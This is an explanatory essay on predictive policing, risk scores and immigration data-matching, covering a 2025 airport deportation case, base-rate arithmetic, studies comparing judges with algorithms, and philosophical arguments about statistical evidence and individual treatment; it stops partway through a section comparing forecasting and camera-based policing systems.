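# Predictive policing, risk scores and immigration enforcement: human judgement, automated suspicion and accountability

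## How a calculation comes to mark someone as suspect

Police forces, courts and immigration agencies use software to help decide whom to watch, stop, detain or release. Some programs forecast which streets burglars will target next, or rank residents by the chance that they will shoot someone or be shot. Others estimate whether a defendant will return to court, or compare airline passenger lists with deportation orders. The result is automated suspicion, which is suspicion of a person, vehicle or place that comes from a computed flag or score rather than from an official's own observation or investigation.

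A simple example is the arrest of Any Lucia Lopez Belloza, a nineteen-year-old student, at Boston's Logan Airport on 20 November 2025. She was about to board a flight to visit her family in Texas when her boarding pass failed to scan and federal agents took her away. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, had been sending lists of travellers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. ICE compares those lists with its own database of deportation orders, and an ICE office in California had flagged her flight to officers in Boston, according to *Immigration agents are using air passenger data for deportation effort*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Spokesman-Review. The deportation order against her dated from her childhood. ICE flew her to Honduras two days after the arrest, although a judge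 had ordered the previous evening that she stay in the United States for 72 hours.

In *Lopez Belloza v. Hyde*, Stearns (2026), the federal judge who took over the case, set out how that happened. The ICE officer on duty learned of the order within minutes but did not enter a "Z-Hold", the flag that alerts officers in other districts, because he thought the order no longer applied once she had left Massachusetts. Government lawyers apologised in court, but a spokeswoman for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and TSA, later denied that there had been any mistake, in a statement that Boston 25 News printed in *Federal judge orders Babson College student deported to Honduras to be returned*. "It might not be anybody's fault, but she was the victim of it," Stearns said at the hearing, as Casey (2026) reported in *Trump is sorry for deporting college student who flew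 home to surprise*.

### From a record to an act

The tools differ considerably in how they work, but they follow the same steps. Records go into a model or a set of weights, which produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. The flag reaches an official as a recommendation, and the official acts. In a plain data match, such as the one at Logan, the score is just yes or no. People make choices at every step, and most of these people are not the ones who make the arrest.

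Someone has to decide which records to collect and what they may be used for. TSA's Secure Flight programme dates from 2007, and its purpose under the regulation was to check passengers against terrorist watchlists. Officials later chose to use its records for immigration enforcement, and Reuters' *Exclusive-ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from US airport security* (2026) revealed that the programme had supplied ICE with records on more than 31,000 travellers by February 2026. The two agencies formalised the arrangement in May 2025, according to documents that a watchdog group obtained through a lawsuit (Government Executive, 2026). Police records also depend on choices about where to look. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that supports some forms of crime prediction, concedes that such data show where police have been looking, which is not necessarily where most crime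 happens.

The designer of a model chooses what it predicts. Databases record reports, arrests and convictions, not crime itself, so a model trained on arrests predicts arrests. The designer also chooses which facts count, such as age, criminal record or known associates. In a checklist, people decide how many points each fact is worth. In machine learning, an algorithm calculates each fact's weight from past cases, though people still choose those cases and the outcome to predict.

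The output may be a probability, a band, or a number on an arbitrary scale. Chicago's police scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in a shooting, and by 2016, the R Street Institute reports, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention. Setting such a threshold requires a judgement, because a lower one catches more of the people an agency is looking for but also more of the people it has no reason to trouble. Statistics alone cannot determine how to weigh one against the other.

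A flag usually reaches an official without most of this background. A former official told the Times that ICE officers near airports received a flight number, a departure time and a photograph, sometimes only hours before take-off. *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* (Susser, 2021) describes a system called Beware, which rated people green, yellow or red for police on their way to an emergency call. The colour showed how dangerous someone might be to the officers but gave no reasons for the rating.

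An official must then respond to the software's output. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls this the "handoff problem" in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop. Her example is an officer who has seen several forecasts for one part of town and starts to concentrate on it of his own accord, without a tip or a current forecast. He is extrapolating from predictions he remembers, which is not how the software was meant to be used.

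This link is where an official can exercise case-specific judgement, which means weighing the facts of the case, including those not covered by any form or model, and being able to give reasons for the decision. Lopez Belloza's case had such facts. Stearns seriously doubted that a child of eleven would have known of the deportation order, or understood what it meant if she had. A database match cannot show what she knew or understood. Whether the agents at the gate were able to consider this is a separate question.

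### Four kinds of tool

Place-based forecasts predict where and when crime will be recorded, and commanders use them to direct patrols. PredPol, once the most widely used product, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Risk terrain modelling instead maps features that tend to go with crime, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can mark a spot where no crime has yet been reported. Some of these statistical models are simple enough for an outsider to follow, but newer commercial products may use machine learning.

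Person-based lists, such as Chicago's, rank named people by their predicted risk of offending or becoming a victim. The methods range from assigning points for past arrests to social network analysis, which starts from known offenders and works outwards through their associates. Susser points out that social network analysis can put people who have never had any contact with the police into a police database.

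Risk scores for release or parole estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Many are weighted checklists that add up points for youth, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings, then sort the totals into bands. A clerk could calculate such a score by hand. ICE uses a similar tool to recommend detention or release.

Immigration targeting tools are the most varied of the four. The airport programme matches data and makes no predictions. The Automated Targeting System, run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), compares travellers and cargo with enforcement data using "risk-based scenarios", according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017). Official notices from 2006, summarised in IT Law Wiki's *Automated Targeting System*, suggest that in practice these scenarios have been a large body of rules that staff keep revising.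 Other tools learn from data. DHS's public AI inventory classes its *Hurricane Score*, which estimates who in an ICE monitoring programme will abscond, as predictive machine learning. It lists *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE), which extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants, as generative AI.

All of this is called AI, and official counts do little to distinguish the methods. CBP listed 83 uses of AI in 2025 and ICE 51, together more than half of the DHS total, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS gave 35 of its law-enforcement uses the federal label "high impact", which depends on whether the output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with legal or similar effects, not on the method used.

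The method still affects how someone can contest a result. A person can dispute a checklist line by line if the agency will show it, but a machine-learning model may have no such lines to dispute. A data match goes wrong when the record is false, out of date or belongs to someone else, and this is not rare. After 2001 the federal government added immigration files to the national crime database that police consult during ordinary work. The Migration Policy Institute's *Seeking to Ramp Up Deportations, the Trump Administration Quietly Expands a Vast Web of Data* reports that, for 42 per cent of the immigration hits between 2002 and 2004, DHS could not confirm that the person had violated immigration law.

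### What the law asks and what the numbers mean

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so an officer needs reasonable suspicion to briefly stop a driver or pedestrian. This means specific, articulable facts that point to wrongdoing by the person stopped. Courts look at the "totality of the circumstances", and Joh told the National Academies workshop that the Supreme Court has resisted putting a number on reasonable suspicion. An arrest or a search warrant requires probable cause, a higher standard that also has no set percentage. Immigration arrests often rest on an administrative warrant, signed by an agency official, not a judge.

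The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a tool looks for. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the trait whom the tool flags. A tool is calibrated if about X per cent of the people given a score of X per cent turn out to have the trait.

Suppose 1,000,000 drivers use a road and 100 of them are smugglers, a base rate of 0.01 per cent. A tool flags 90 per cent of the smugglers and 1 per cent of everyone else.

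| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other drivers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All drivers | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 drivers whom the tool flags, 90 are smugglers, which is 0.89 per cent, or about one in 112. More than 99 per cent of flagged drivers are therefore innocent, though people often misread a false positive rate of 1 per cent as meaning that only 1 per cent of them are. The seller could truthfully advertise that the tool sorts 99 per cent of drivers correctly, but a tool that never flagged anybody would sort 99.99 per cent of them correctly.

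The main problem is the base rate. On a road where one driver in 100 is a smuggler, the same tool would flag 9,000 smugglers and 9,900 other drivers, so nearly half of its flags would be right. On the original road, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 11,000 for half of its flags to be right. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warns that software which searches licence-plate records for odd journeys will "inevitably sweep in far more innocent people than actual wrongdoers" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns 'suspicious'*). He gives no error rates for any such product, but the arithmetic supports his warning for rare crimes.

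The flag can still be useful. A flagged driver in the example is 89 times as likely to be a smuggler as a driver picked at random, which could be a good reason to check the records again but a poor one to search the car. A calibrated tool would show the officer how weak the evidence is by printing the probability that the driver is a smuggler, "0.9 per cent", beside each flagged plate. If the tool prints only "suspicious", the officer has to guess how strong the evidence is.

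Matching against known deportation orders is different, because every correct match is a person with an order. Even so, nobody outside the government can say how often the airport flags are right. A former ICE official told the Times that 75 per cent of the flags in the official's region led to arrests, while Reuters counted just over 800 arrests from the 31,000 records. Neither figure gives an error rate, because agents may not reach a correctly flagged traveller in time, and they can arrest the wrong person on a bad record.

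### A short history

Officials made such calculations long before they had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois to score them on 21 factors, giving one point for each factor associated with success on parole. Illinois began using tables of this kind in its parole decisions in the 1930s. Police had been mapping crimes with pins on a wall since about 1900. Susser describes how police moved to computerised maps in the 1990s, while William Bratton's New York police built CompStat, which used crime data to hold local commanders to account. In 2009 the research arm of the US Justice Department paid seven police agencies to develop predictive models. The R Street Institute reports that forecasting has since declined as a separate product, and that vendors now include it in larger packages with cameras and other sensors.

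The attacks of 11 September 2001 pushed immigration control the same way. Many people blamed them on agencies' failure to share information, and the government responded by linking its databases and screening travellers in bulk. By 2016 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, was in court seeking documents on a DHS program that gave travellers "risk assessment" scores. EPIC's *Automated Targeting System* page quotes the group's lawyer complaining that travellers "don't know how the scores are being generated". Local police joined in through Secure Communities, which checked the immigration status of people booked into custody and reached every local force in the country under President Obama. The airport programme of 2025 applied the same idea to people who had not been arrested.

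Four views of the practice have serious defenders. Some hold that a tested calculation predicts better and more evenly than officials relying on their own judgement, so an agency that refuses to use it will make more mistakes. Others answer that the state may act against a person only on facts about that person, however accurate the statistics about similar people are. A third group accepts the tools as advice, provided that an official actually makes the decision and is free to depart from the advice. A fourth wants police and immigration agencies to stop using the tools, because it thinks no safeguard can repair the records and institutions the tools depend on.

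## The view that calculation improves on officials' judgement

Supporters of scoring compare it with what an agency would do without it. An official without a score still has to predict whether a defendant will return to court, or whether a man on the pavement has a gun, and does so from training, memory and impressions. Joh likewise said at the National Academies workshop that anyone assessing data-driven tools should compare them with the alternatives, and that policing has traditionally involved a lot of discretion. She wants the tools to aid officers, not replace their judgement. The strongest supporters argue that calculation usually predicts better than officials do.

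### Meehl's comparison

The evidence for this view goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of predicting from the same information about a person. In the clinical method, someone considers the information, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the statistical or "mechanical" method, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time.

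Meehl also separated gathering information from combining it, a distinction that Grove and Lloyd call crucial in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*. If a parole officer interviews a prisoner and rates his remorse from one to five, a formula can use that rating even though it is a human observation. The case for the formula can therefore hold even if officials are good observers, as long as they are worse than the formula at weighing a dozen observations against each other.

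Few studies had tested this by 1954, but most later ones reached the same result. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons and found that the mechanical method almost always did as well or better. No more than 5 per cent of the studies favoured the clinician, according to Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

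The advantage of formulas over experts is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) combined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and reported only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Many of these studies also concern health, which is very different from a traffic stop or a bail hearing. Still, if an expert is only as accurate as a formula, an agency has little reason to prefer the expert, since the formula is cheaper to run and easier to check.

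### Like cases, different officials

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but officials often don't. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), collects much of the evidence about judges. Where a court assigns cases more or less at random, each judge should see roughly the same mix of defendants, so a large gap in their decisions must come from the judges. In New York City, the pretrial release rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher for the most lenient fifth of judges than for the strictest fifth.

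Individual judges are also inconsistent over time. Louisiana judges handed down sentences about 6 per cent longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied there. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite a finding that immigration judges ruled for applicants less often on hot days, but Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School found coding errors in the original study, and the effect disappeared when he used a larger sample.

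Police practice varies as well. NYCLU (2019), the New York affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, compared frisk rates across the city for 2014 to 2017. Officers in one Bronx precinct reported frisking 86 per cent of the people they stopped, against 37 per cent in the precinct that includes Manhattan's financial district. This is weaker evidence than the figures on judges, because pedestrians were not randomly assigned to precincts and the stops may have differed.

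A judge could be consistent and still predict badly. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Race also enters into judges' decisions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated that differences in defendants' actual risk explain about a third of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City, and attributed the rest to the way judges decide.

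### The New York bail study

The best-known estimate of how much calculation could improve on officials' judgement comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Ludwig, Mullainathan and a colleague. They used about 758,000 decisions on whether to release New York defendants before trial, and trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The model used the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race.

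Some of the results need little statistical analysis. Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those they released then missed court. To show that the model would have made better decisions overall, though, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem. The data show what a defendant did only if a judge released him, so nobody knows whether the defendants who were jailed would have come back to court.

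A jailed defendant might not have behaved like a released one with the same charge, record and age, because the judge saw things that are missing from the data. One man's family might have come to the hearing and promised to bring him back, while another man with an identical file stood alone and swore at the clerk. If judges jail the second kind of man more often, estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved from the records of released ones will understate their risk and overstate the model's performance.

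Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 60 of a similar 100. The researchers know whether each of the lenient judge's 85 missed court, and they have the model pick the 25 riskiest to jail. That leaves 60 released defendants, the same number as the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 60 missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge. The researchers never have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the model only jails people the lenient judge released. The method requires that the two judges saw similar defendants, which is why the near-random assignment of cases matters so much.

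The study's headline figures come from a simulation in which the model could also release people whom judges had jailed. Crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number jailed, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here is mainly failure to appear in court. These estimates require guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers also tested how the gains would change if those defendants were riskier than they appeared from their files. The gains are best read as an upper limit, since no judge in the study used the model, and judges who receive a score can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

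The economist Ashesh Rambachan's later study of New York bail decisions gave a more cautious estimate, that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The article also says that algorithms would be 20 per cent more accurate than judges, but that doesn't follow, because Rambachan's figure is the share of judges who make these mistakes, not a gain in accuracy.

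### Testing suspicion after the fact

Researchers can also use a model to assess how good officials' suspicions were after they have acted on them. New York police recorded 2.9 million stops between 2008 and 2012, and officers gave criminal possession of a weapon as the suspected crime in about 760,000 of them. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) estimated how likely it was, at the moment of each of these stops, that the person had a weapon.

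The researchers began with the form that officers fill in after a stop. It records the time and place, the person's age, sex, race and build, and the officer's reasons, such as "furtive movements" or a "suspicious bulge". They used only what an officer could have known beforehand, and added how often earlier weapon stops nearby had found a weapon. They fitted the model to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010, then used it to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in about 288,000 stops from the next two years. The model was well calibrated.

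Officers found a weapon in only 3 per cent of the later stops, usually a knife. About a tenth of the weapons were guns, so roughly one stop in 330 produced a gun. In 43 per cent of the stops, the chance of finding any weapon had been less than 1 per cent, which made the officer's suspicion about as weak a guide as the computed flag on the imaginary smuggling road.

In *Floyd v. City of New York*, which found the city's stop practices unconstitutional, an expert sorted officers' stated reasons by hand into adequate and inadequate ones. By that method only 5 per cent of all stops looked unjustified, although the judge thought the true figure was probably much higher. A stop counted as justified if the officer ticked both "furtive movements" and "high crime area". Goel and colleagues could use their model to check how often people stopped for such reasons had a weapon, which the stated reasons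 alone could not show. They don't claim that every stop with less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a weapon was illegal, because courts have never put a number on reasonable suspicion.

The hit rate was 11 per cent for white people, 3.6 per cent for Hispanic people and 2.5 per cent for Black people. Much of the difference came from where police made the stops, because officers stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing. To separate race from place, the researchers took each stop of a Black person and had the model predict the result for a white person in otherwise identical circumstances. The predicted hit rate rose from 2.5 to 3.8 per cent, which suggests that officers needed less evidence to stop a Black person than a white person.

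Police could have found half of the weapons by making only the 6 per cent of stops most likely to turn one up. That implies that about one in four of those stops would have found a weapon, compared with about one in 60 of the rest. Even a rule with three weighted criteria, simple enough for an officer to work out on the street, would have recovered most of the weapons with 8 per cent of the stops.

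This rule could only block stops that an officer already wanted to make. The model was trained on data about people whom police had stopped, so it may be wrong about everyone else, which is the selective labels problem again. It also relied on accounts that officers wrote after the stops, and some officers follow "scripts of suspicion" when they justify a stop. These are good reasons not to use such a model to choose suspects. They cast less doubt on the finding that many stops had almost no chance of success, unless officers regularly failed to record the weapons they found.

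Stops became much rarer after the study period, but later findings are similar. The NYCLU found that over 93 per cent of frisks between 2014 and 2017 turned up no weapon, although the law allows officers to frisk someone only when they reasonably suspect a weapon. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues, in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, concluded that stops in Nashville and New York fell disproportionately on communities of colour without achieving their stated safety goals.

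### Why a written rule may be fairer

Supporters also make the moral argument that people can read a written rule, test it on past cases and change it if it is wrong. They cannot do this with a hunch, and an officer who stops too many Black pedestrians may sincerely believe that race plays no part. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that it is "easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers".

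Using New York bail data, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that a sophisticated algorithm discriminated against Black defendants even though it never received their race, because its other inputs differed between Black and white defendants who would have behaved in the same way. In a later version of this work (2024), they measured and removed those differences, and the corrected algorithms also predicted more accurately. No one can adjust a judge's reasoning this directly, although training and appeals may help.

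Officials in New York used a similar argument to send fewer people to jail. Elizabeth Glazer, who ran the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, said judges were setting bail for defendants who were statistically likely to return to court anyway, and the city built a tool to identify them. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the same office, quotes Scott Levy of the Bronx Defenders, a public-defender organisation, who objected that the tool was "codifying these structural inequalities" under the guise of science. Both could be right, because a tool can free more people than judges would and still distribute the remaining detention unfairly.

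The argument works only if someone can inspect the rule. Chicago refused to disclose the variables behind its list of likely shooters and victims, so residents had no more chance of correcting it than of correcting an officer's hunch. Ludwig and Mullainathan, whose paper acknowledges funding for building a New York algorithm, accept that some tools have been no more accurate than the judges they were meant to improve on. They blame poor construction, and rules that give agencies and vendors little reason to do better.

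Recent defences of predictive policing therefore come with conditions. At the National Academies workshop, Ludwig said giving up on data-driven policing would be a lost opportunity, but also called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to weigh the costs and benefits of police technology. The R Street Institute puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category and prefers open models to proprietary ones, partly because patrol forecasts have performed worse in rigorous field trials than their vendors reported.

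### What the recorded outcome leaves out

The main objection is that all these comparisons use a recorded outcome to measure whether a decision was good. A judge might release a mother who will probably miss a hearing, because her children would go into care if she were in jail. If she misses it, the release is counted as a mistake, although the judge may have foreseen the risk and thought it worth taking. Rambachan himself warns that whether replacing judges would be an improvement depends on the goals of the justice system.

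Defenders reply that bail is a good test because the law limits the judge to deciding whether the defendant will come back and, in many places, whether he is dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence or limiting racial disparities. They found that the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. Defenders add that if a designer leaves out a goal, it can be added and everyone can then argue about how much weight it should get, whereas a judge balances the same goals in private.

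That reply is strong for bail but weaker elsewhere. A criminal sentence also depends on what the offender deserves and whether he is sorry, and no later event shows whether the judge got those right. A better prediction would not have helped Lopez Belloza at Logan Airport, where the match was correct. The difficult question was whether to act on an order issued when she was a child, and no database records the right answer.

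## The view that suspicion must rest on the individual case

Many critics of automated suspicion think the state wrongs a person if it treats him as a suspect merely because of what similar people do, and that it owes him a reason based on his own conduct. They accept that a formula may predict more accurately than an official, but better predictions would not resolve their objection.

### Weizenbaum on judgement and calculation

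One of the earliest critics was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's sentences back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*.

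Weizenbaum used "calculation" to mean a logical process that can have only one outcome. Judgement also involves non-mathematical factors, such as emotions. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his book, describes this as the difference between deciding, which a programmer can automate, and choosing, which a programmer cannot.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, argued that a computer's intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns because a computer does not learn about the world by growing up among people. His examples were the work of judges and psychiatrists. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he wrote that a computer might reach correct decisions in their place, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since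 nobody knows how to make a computer wise. The AI researcher John McCarthy, in a hostile review, had taken him to mean that computers would be too stupid to judge, but Weizenbaum replied that he had set no limit on how intelligent they could become. His limit is a moral one, so a more powerful computer would not remove it.

Weizenbaum believed that people are dehumanised when others treat them as less than whole persons. A surgeon has to see the patient partly as an object to operate, but should never entirely lose sight of the person. Weizenbaum feared that psychotherapy by machine would teach patients to see themselves as objects, even if it relieved their symptoms. Berry (2023) notes in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt's description of policy-makers who "did not judge; they calculated".

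Arendt's policy-makers were human, which suggests that the objection does not depend on computers. Peeters and Schuilenburg's *Machine justice* (2018) describes risk tools as a new form of bureaucratic procedure, which has spread into policing and sentencing, where professionals used to rely on their own judgement. A clerk who sorted defendants with a paper checklist would be open to much the same criticism.

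The philosopher James Moor thought Weizenbaum had tried to settle by argument something people can only find out by testing. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished decisions with clear standards from those with fuzzy ones. For example, if someone regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether he can explain his choices. No such record can show whether a professor grades well, so we have to examine the professor's reasons. Moor believed that a computer could in principle give good reasons too. His example was MYCIN, a medical program with more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

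Moor was right that Weizenbaum had not shown that a computer's reasons must always be unacceptable. But Moor also set a demanding standard, writing that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. A bail score with a good record might meet it, but a bare number could not justify the length of a prison sentence, because there would be no reasons to examine.

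### The prisoner in the yard

Weizenbaum worried about what computers should decide. Philosophers of law have long debated whether statistics alone can prove someone guilty, a related question that arises even when a human jury decides.

Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* describes a well-known example. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one prisoner standing against the wall and refusing to join in, but nobody can tell who he is. If the authorities prosecute any one of the hundred, the probability that he is guilty is 99 per cent, which is higher than the 90 to 95 per cent confidence that commentators usually equate with proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most people nevertheless think that a court should not convict him.

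The risk of a mistake does not explain this. If courts convicted all 100 prisoners, they would convict one innocent man. If they convicted 100 defendants in unrelated cases, on ordinary evidence that made each 95 per cent likely to be guilty, they would convict about five innocent people. Yet most of us would accept the ordinary convictions and reject the statistical ones.

In a similar example, a venue sold 10 seats for a concert but 80 people turned up. The probability that any one of them got in without paying is 70/80, or 87.5 per cent. This is below the usual figure for a criminal conviction, though it would reach 95 per cent if the venue had sold only four seats. It is far above the 50 per cent that a claimant must exceed in most civil cases, but a civil verdict against any one of them on this evidence alone still seems wrong.

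Courts generally treat eyewitness and statistical evidence differently, even when the probabilities are equal. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives the example of a bus that has caused harm. If a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time recognises it as a Blue Bus Company bus, courts will accept her testimony. If there is no witness but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, courts will generally refuse to hold it liable. Enoch and Fisher observe in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts often refuse even to admit such statistics.

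### Three accounts of what is missing

In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the statistics lack a causal link to the act. A gambling debt is evidence of theft because it may have led the thief to steal, and fingerprints are evidence because the thief left them. The evidence and the crime can also have a common cause, as when rage leads a man to abuse a police officer and, later that evening, to attack a pedestrian. The 99 per cent figure has no such connection with what any particular prisoner did. Thomson thought a causal link could provide a kind of guarantee that a high probability could not.

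It is hard to say exactly which causal links count. Gardiner discusses a man who walks past the concert, sees that many people are getting in free, and decides to join them. The number of gatecrashers helped cause his offence, but it is no better as evidence against him than against someone who bought a ticket. A defender of Thomson could reply that the relevant cause is that the man noticed the crowd, and that evidence he noticed it would be evidence about him.

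The account has a more serious problem with innocent suspects. An innocent man has committed no crime that could have caused any evidence, so it seems there could never be individual evidence against him. Yet police can have good reason to suspect an innocent person. An officer who sees a man run out of a shop while the alarm is ringing should probably stop him, even if he turns out to be running for a bus.

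Enoch and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. You can be almost certain that you have lost, but you do not know it, because you would be just as certain if you had won. If you check the numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if the chance of a misprint makes the risk of error the same, because the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won.

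The same reasoning applies to the prison yard. If the accused had been the man against the wall, the prosecutor would still have calculated a 99 per cent probability of guilt, but a guard who claimed to have seen him attack would probably have given a different account. DNA evidence shows that being statistical does not by itself make evidence inadequate. Lawyers usually classify a DNA match from a database search as statistical, but if someone else had left the blood at the scene, the accused's DNA would most probably not have matched.

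Enoch and colleagues argue that courts should care whether their beliefs are sensitive because this affects people's incentives to obey the law. They do not think that the law should value knowledge for its own sake, and *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, also denies that a defect such as insensitivity is enough to rule statistics out. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, illustrates the point about incentives with a concert at which 99 per cent of the audience has not paid. You bought a ticket, but the authorities prosecute you because most people there did not. Your choice to obey the law made no difference to how the law treated you. If people expect to be punished for what others do, they have less reason to behave well themselves.

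David Wasserman and Amit Pundik explain the wrong in terms of moral agency, the capacity to act on reasons and to do otherwise. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) summarises their position as an objection to evidence that does not treat people as autonomous and able to deliberate. A court blames a man because he could have chosen differently, but if it infers what he did from how others behaved, it seems to assume that he would do the same.

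This account is a stronger objection to prediction than to the prison-yard conviction, because the prisoners have already acted. A defendant awaiting trial may not yet have decided whether to return to court. If a judge jails him because of his risk score, he loses the chance to show that he would have returned.

### The right to be treated as an individual

Many people express these objections as a right to be treated as an individual. Geddes argues that modern criminal law justifies its severe penalties partly by examining what the particular defendant intended and was able to do. A risk score instead describes him through "statistical peers", and gives less weight to the reasons he might stay out of trouble than to what he has in common with past offenders. Burgess's parole factors included the nationality or race of the prisoner's father. Geddes acknowledges that premodern trials also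 relied heavily on a person's reputation, and she does not call for a ban on algorithms in court.

It is hard to say what this right requires. It might require officials to consider more facts about each person, but then a program that considers hundreds of facts about a defendant would treat him more individually than a busy judge who considers only a few, which is not what most supporters of the right have in mind. It might instead require evidence "about" the individual, but Enoch and colleagues warn that this only renames the problem, because the company's share of the buses is also evidence about the bus that caused the harm.

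A more promising interpretation is that officials should give weight to the person's choices and listen to his explanation. This is close to case-specific judgement, but it concerns more than the quality of the evidence. The deportation order named Lopez Belloza, so ICE did not judge her by what similar people had done, but she could still complain if nobody considered her explanation.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejected the contrast between individual and general evidence. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argued that all evidence, including eyewitness testimony, depends on generalisations from other cases. If a witness says that a bus was blue, we believe her because we think people with normal eyesight usually recognise colours in that light and at that distance. We cannot assess her testimony without relying on what we know about other witnesses.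 Schauer thought we should ask whether a generalisation is sound and whether there is some special reason not to use it, as there may be with race.

Enoch and colleagues accept the factual point that, of 100 buses their witness identifies as belonging to the Blue Bus Company, about 30 will belong to someone else. Schauer's argument defeats any version of the right that forbids officials to generalise. It is weaker against the idea of sensitivity, because the witness would probably have said something different if the bus had been red, while the company's market share would have stayed the same. Supporters of the right could therefore stop demanding evidence free of generalisation and instead ask for evidence that would probably have been different if the person had acted differently.

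### A test for evidence from an unjust society

Loi and colleagues think that neither agency nor sensitivity explains why predictive policing seems unfair. They compare two imaginary systems. One uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area. If minority neighbourhoods have more violent crime, both systems will send more police there, and more innocent residents will face mistaken stops. The forecasting system still seems less fair, even if its designers adjust it until both systems have the same false positive rate.

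Loi and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting the agency account. People's circumstances and character make their behaviour partly predictable, but most theories of free will allow that they are still free. The forecasts are also about neighbourhoods, not any resident's choices. Finally, they imagine two tools that predict reoffending, one from income and postcode and the other from stress hormones and heart rate. Neither accounts for a person's ability to deliberate, but they expect many people to find the physiological tool less troubling.

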